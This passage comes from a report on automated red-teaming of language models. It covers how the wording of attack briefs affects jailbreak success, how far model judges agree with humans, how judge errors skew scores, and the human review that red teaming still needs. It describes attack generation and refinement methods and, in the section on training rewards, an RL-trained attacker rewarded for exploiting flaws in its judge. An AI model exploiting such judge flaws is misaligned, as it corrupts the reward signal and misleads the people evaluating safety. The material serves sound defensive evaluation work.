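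GLM-4.7-Flash then wrote 100 attacks for each brief and refined them with PAIR. The attacks against five open models totaled 22,500, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

Simple averages can mislead here, because the briefs also differed in ways the researchers hadn't assigned. Long briefs might be more common for one kind of harm, for example. The researchers therefore fitted a mixed model, which estimates several influences at once:

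log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + detail + length + examples + definitions + harm + template + target.

p is the chance that an attack succeeds, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The four terms after the baseline are estimates of how much each property of a brief raises or lowers those odds. The final three terms adjust for the kind of harm, the source template and the target model, so that a brief doesn't seem more effective just because its target was easy. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats these three adjustments as random draws from bell curves. A wider curve means that the factor has a larger effect on the odds.

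### What changed the success rate

| Property of the brief | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four properties were statistically significant in the mixed model, though it ranked short briefs above long ones after the adjustments.

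The effect of detail depended on the kind of harm. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the brief became more specific. Success rebounded only for psychological harm, from 16.0% at the intermediate level to 22.7% at the specific one. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, success with physical harm fell from 13.9% for the broad briefs to 5.3% for the specific ones, probably because naming a well-guarded harm triggers refusals. But the briefs also changed topic from one level to the next. The intermediate brief for autonomy harm was about copyright, and the specific one asked for a long passage from a novel. Because each kind of harm had only one such sequence of briefs, the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of topic.

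The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than it appears in the table, because each brief inherited these features from its template. Only the Anthropic and UK templates had examples, so the comparison is between two templates with examples and three without. Even if examples made no difference, the two templates with examples would be the most effective two of the five one time in ten. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the templates could explain these results.

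The evidence on length also looks stronger than it is. The mixed model does not adjust for the individual brief, so it treats the roughly 460 attacks from one brief as separate evidence about length, even though the brief's wording is the same for all of them.

#### Instructions compared with the choice of model

Switching from one kind of harm to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching from one target model to another typically changed them by a factor of 1.31. From a starting rate of 17%, increases of this size would raise success to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

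That conclusion depends on the five targets being about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added an unnamed proprietary frontier model, the factor for the target rose to about 5.7, enough to raise a 17% success rate to 54% or lower it to 3.5%. Once the comparison includes a well-defended model, the choice of model affects the success rate far more than the brief does.

According to the paper's abstract, the patterns also held with a frontier model as attacker and as target, but the full results are mixed. In the combined data for six targets, all four effects kept the same direction. On the frontier target alone, length had no clear effect. With a frontier model as the attacker, detail and length still mattered, but examples and definitions were clearly significant only when the researchers removed the adjustment for the template. The effect of detail held up best, though the cause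 could be either the detail itself or the topic.

### What a brief does to a score and to training data

If one evaluator tested GLM-5.2 with the broad briefs on physical harm and another used the specific ones, they would report failure rates of about 14% and 5% for the same model, attacker and judge. A score therefore depends partly on who wrote the brief, and comparing two models requires using the same brief for both. Evaluators should also publish the brief or, if its wording could help attackers, describe it along the thirteen dimensions.

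In alignment training, the brief limits which failures the model can learn from. A brief about physical harm won't produce many attacks that test for copyright violations, just as Anthropic's 2022 instructions produced no attempts to get malicious code. This is an inference, because the 2026 study didn't train a model on its attacks, but it suggests that an evaluation should keep its brief fixed, whereas a developer collecting training data can combine attacks from many briefs. Rewriting a brief takes almost no effort, and a program can discard the attacks that fail.

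No people attacked the models in this experiment. The templates were written for human testers, who can ask questions or ignore a suggestion, so the templates could affect them more, less or differently. The study also used only one main attacker and one attack method, which the researchers chose partly because it was neither the weakest nor the strongest available.

Relying on Gemini as the only judge adds another uncertainty. If it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless responses under one brief and 15% under another, those errors alone would create a gap of four to five percentage points, at least as large as the gaps for length and definitions. The researchers acknowledge that a different judge could have given completely different success rates.

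### How often model judges agree with people

In studies from 2025 and 2026, agreement between model judges and people ranges from excellent to little better than chance. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses drawn at random from 32,491. The experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time, and three model judges agreed with them between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time. In *RedDarwin* (2026), the judge agreed with two people 95% and 96% of the time on 100 responses. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, did barely better than chance.

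Part of the explanation is probably which responses people checked. If a judge labels 900 plain refusals correctly but gets only half of 100 harder responses right, it agrees with people 95% of the time, even though it does no better than a coin flip on the harder ones. The *GuidedBench* sample came from all the responses, while the people in the coin-flip study labelled only responses that a judge had already flagged. Those flags determine the attack success rate, so high agreement on a random sample is only limited evidence that the rate is accurate.

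This doesn't explain the result in *RedDarwin*, whose judge counted 47 of the 100 responses as successes. The reported figures imply that one person confirmed 42 of those 47 and the other 44. The judge counted only the top rating on a five-point scale as a success, which may have left fewer borderline cases. It was also a newer model than the judges in the coin-flip study. With good criteria, some judges can be fairly reliable, at least on one set of attacks.

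A developer can't assume that its own judge is one of them. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 279 conversations, using F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real failures the judge catches. The best judge scored 86% and the others 66% and 62%. In tests for *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of attacks spread over several turns, two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the target models. Having several judges vote isn't dependable either, because the coin-flip study found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

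### What judging errors do to a score

An evaluator who knows the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) can correct for them. The true failure rate is approximately

(reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the reported failure rate is 17% and the judge catches 90% of real failures, the true rate is about 14% when the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and about 9% when it wrongly flags 10%.

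The judges' error rates have to be measured on outputs from the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made such mistakes with other models. A correction based on those other models would have left Claude 2.1 looking less safe than it was.

The coin-flip study used a simpler correction, multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, this moved an attack that tries thousands of variations from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction doesn't account for failures the judge missed, because people didn't label the responses it had passed.

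### What judging errors do to a training reward

At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against guardrails, the filters that check requests to and responses from financial-services models. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes two kinds of false win. An attack could appear to get personal data past a detector when it had left the data out. The judge could also credit the attacker with breaking one policy when the response had broken another, or none. In a hypothetical example, the attacker wants a cake recipe, but the target gives out somebody's phone number and the judge records a success. Giving out the number is a real failure, but rewarding the attacker for it teaches it nothing about getting the recipe.

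The bank's researchers found false wins by checking results by hand, but they don't report how common such errors are across all attacks. They now withhold the reward when the required data is missing, a condition that a program can check. They also compared cheaper judges with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the model that had judged the attacks. Because Opus had awarded some of the false wins, a cheaper judge could agree with it more often without being more accurate.

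How much a checker's errors matter depends on whether training can exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automated checks, covers a study in which performance declined only gently when researchers reversed up to 15% of verdicts at random. In another study, the model found outputs that its judge wrongly accepted, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. Empty outputs made up 88% of the judge's false positives. Neither experiment involved red teaming, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning would also be rewarded for finding such mistakes.

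A model can learn to exploit a flaw only if it stumbles on it and the judge rewards it, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out. That may sound reassuring, since only 19 of 174,760 responses from the study's untrained model fitted any of 14 known patterns of cheating. But a rare false win can have a large effect when real wins are scarce. Liu and colleagues generated 12 attacks for each goal and weighted each one by

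(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + 0.1).

If a false win earns a reward of 1 and the other 11 attacks earn 0, the false win has a weight of about 2.4. On an easier goal where six attacks succeed, each success has a weight of only 0.8. As the target becomes safer, false wins make up more of the attacker's successes, and each one influences training more.

### Who decides what to look for

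*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Feffer and four colleagues, had already criticised the lack of agreed structure in red teaming. It examined six exercises and found no standard for what to report. Only half had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. A US executive order then in force mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify which risks to test for, who should take part or what to do with the findings. The researchers thought red teaming could be valuable but warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater". They proposed a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what instructions the testers receive.

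After attending DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, CSET (2024) argued that automation can be used to repeat a prompt and estimate how often it causes a failure, but not to decide which failures a team should look for. The organisers of that year's red-teaming contest had to decide this themselves, and they defined a flaw as a significant departure from the model card, which described how the model should behave. Participants also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to cause the flaw, and a team of judges worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand.

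Language models have since taken over some of this work. They listed goals for OpenAI's attacker and wrote scoring guides for Nvidia's. Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia also tried using the target as the judge during training. A model can also suggest harms that nobody on a team has considered. But people still have to decide whether, for example, a copied novel matters enough to delay a release, and that depends on the law, the product and who might be hurt. CSET's argument is therefore stronger for choosing between harms than for listing them.

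Developers such as OpenAI and Microsoft reply that people will still be needed but can set goals and check samples instead of writing every attack. Feffer and colleagues agree that people are still needed, to write the brief and review harmful outputs. The amount of work this involves still has to be estimated.

### How much work remains

The baseline is the hand-written test, in which people write 3,000 attacks for each of 20 harms to show that each failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. At Anthropic's 2022 rates, this would take up to 6,000 hours and cost $90,000 to $114,000 in wages.

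If a program writes the attacks and a model judges them, checking a few hundred random responses, as the experts did for *GuidedBench*, isn't enough. If the judge flags nothing, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 unflagged responses per harm, nearly all of them, to rule out a missed failure rate of one in a thousand. Giving the judge known failures from a less safe model and measuring how many it catches takes much less work. If it catches 90%, about 3,300 attacks per harm are enough, or 66,000 in total.

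The hours below are a rough estimate, assuming two people read each response, each reading takes two minutes, and the judge flags 5% of responses.

| Human task | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the goals, briefs and scoring guides | One eight-hour day per harm | 160 |
| Test the judge on known failures | 100 responses per harm | 133 |
| Check the judge's flags | 3,300 responses | 220 |
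| Total | | 513 |

Automation would remove more than 90% of the hours, but the savings in wages depend on who does the rest. Feffer and colleagues list one exercise that paid security professionals $2,000 for ten hours. If experts wrote the briefs at that rate and reviewers read the responses for $20 an hour, the remaining work would cost about $39,000. If experts also had to read the responses, it would cost about $103,000, roughly the same as the crowdworkers' wages. These figures leave out computing and engineering. They also understate the benefit of automation, because a manual campaign would need briefs and some checking too.

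The developer saves more when it tests the next version of the model, because it can reuse the briefs. That leaves 353 hours of reading, or about $7,000 at the lower rate. It should still test the judge, because judges can be less accurate on a new model's responses. The known failures may also differ from the new model's, so the judge could miss more than the test suggests.

Training needs less checking, because reviewers are looking for patterns in the judge's mistakes and don't have to confirm every success. If one flaw in the judge accounts for 5% of the rewarded attacks, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including an example. One person could read that sample in two hours, but they would still have to recognise the mistake, and the attacker may find a new flaw by the next round. The bank's training runs produced at most 48 attacks in each of 50 rounds, so one person could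 read all 2,400 in 80 hours. Reviewers of a run on the scale of GPT-Red's would have to rely on samples and keep taking new ones as the attacker changes.
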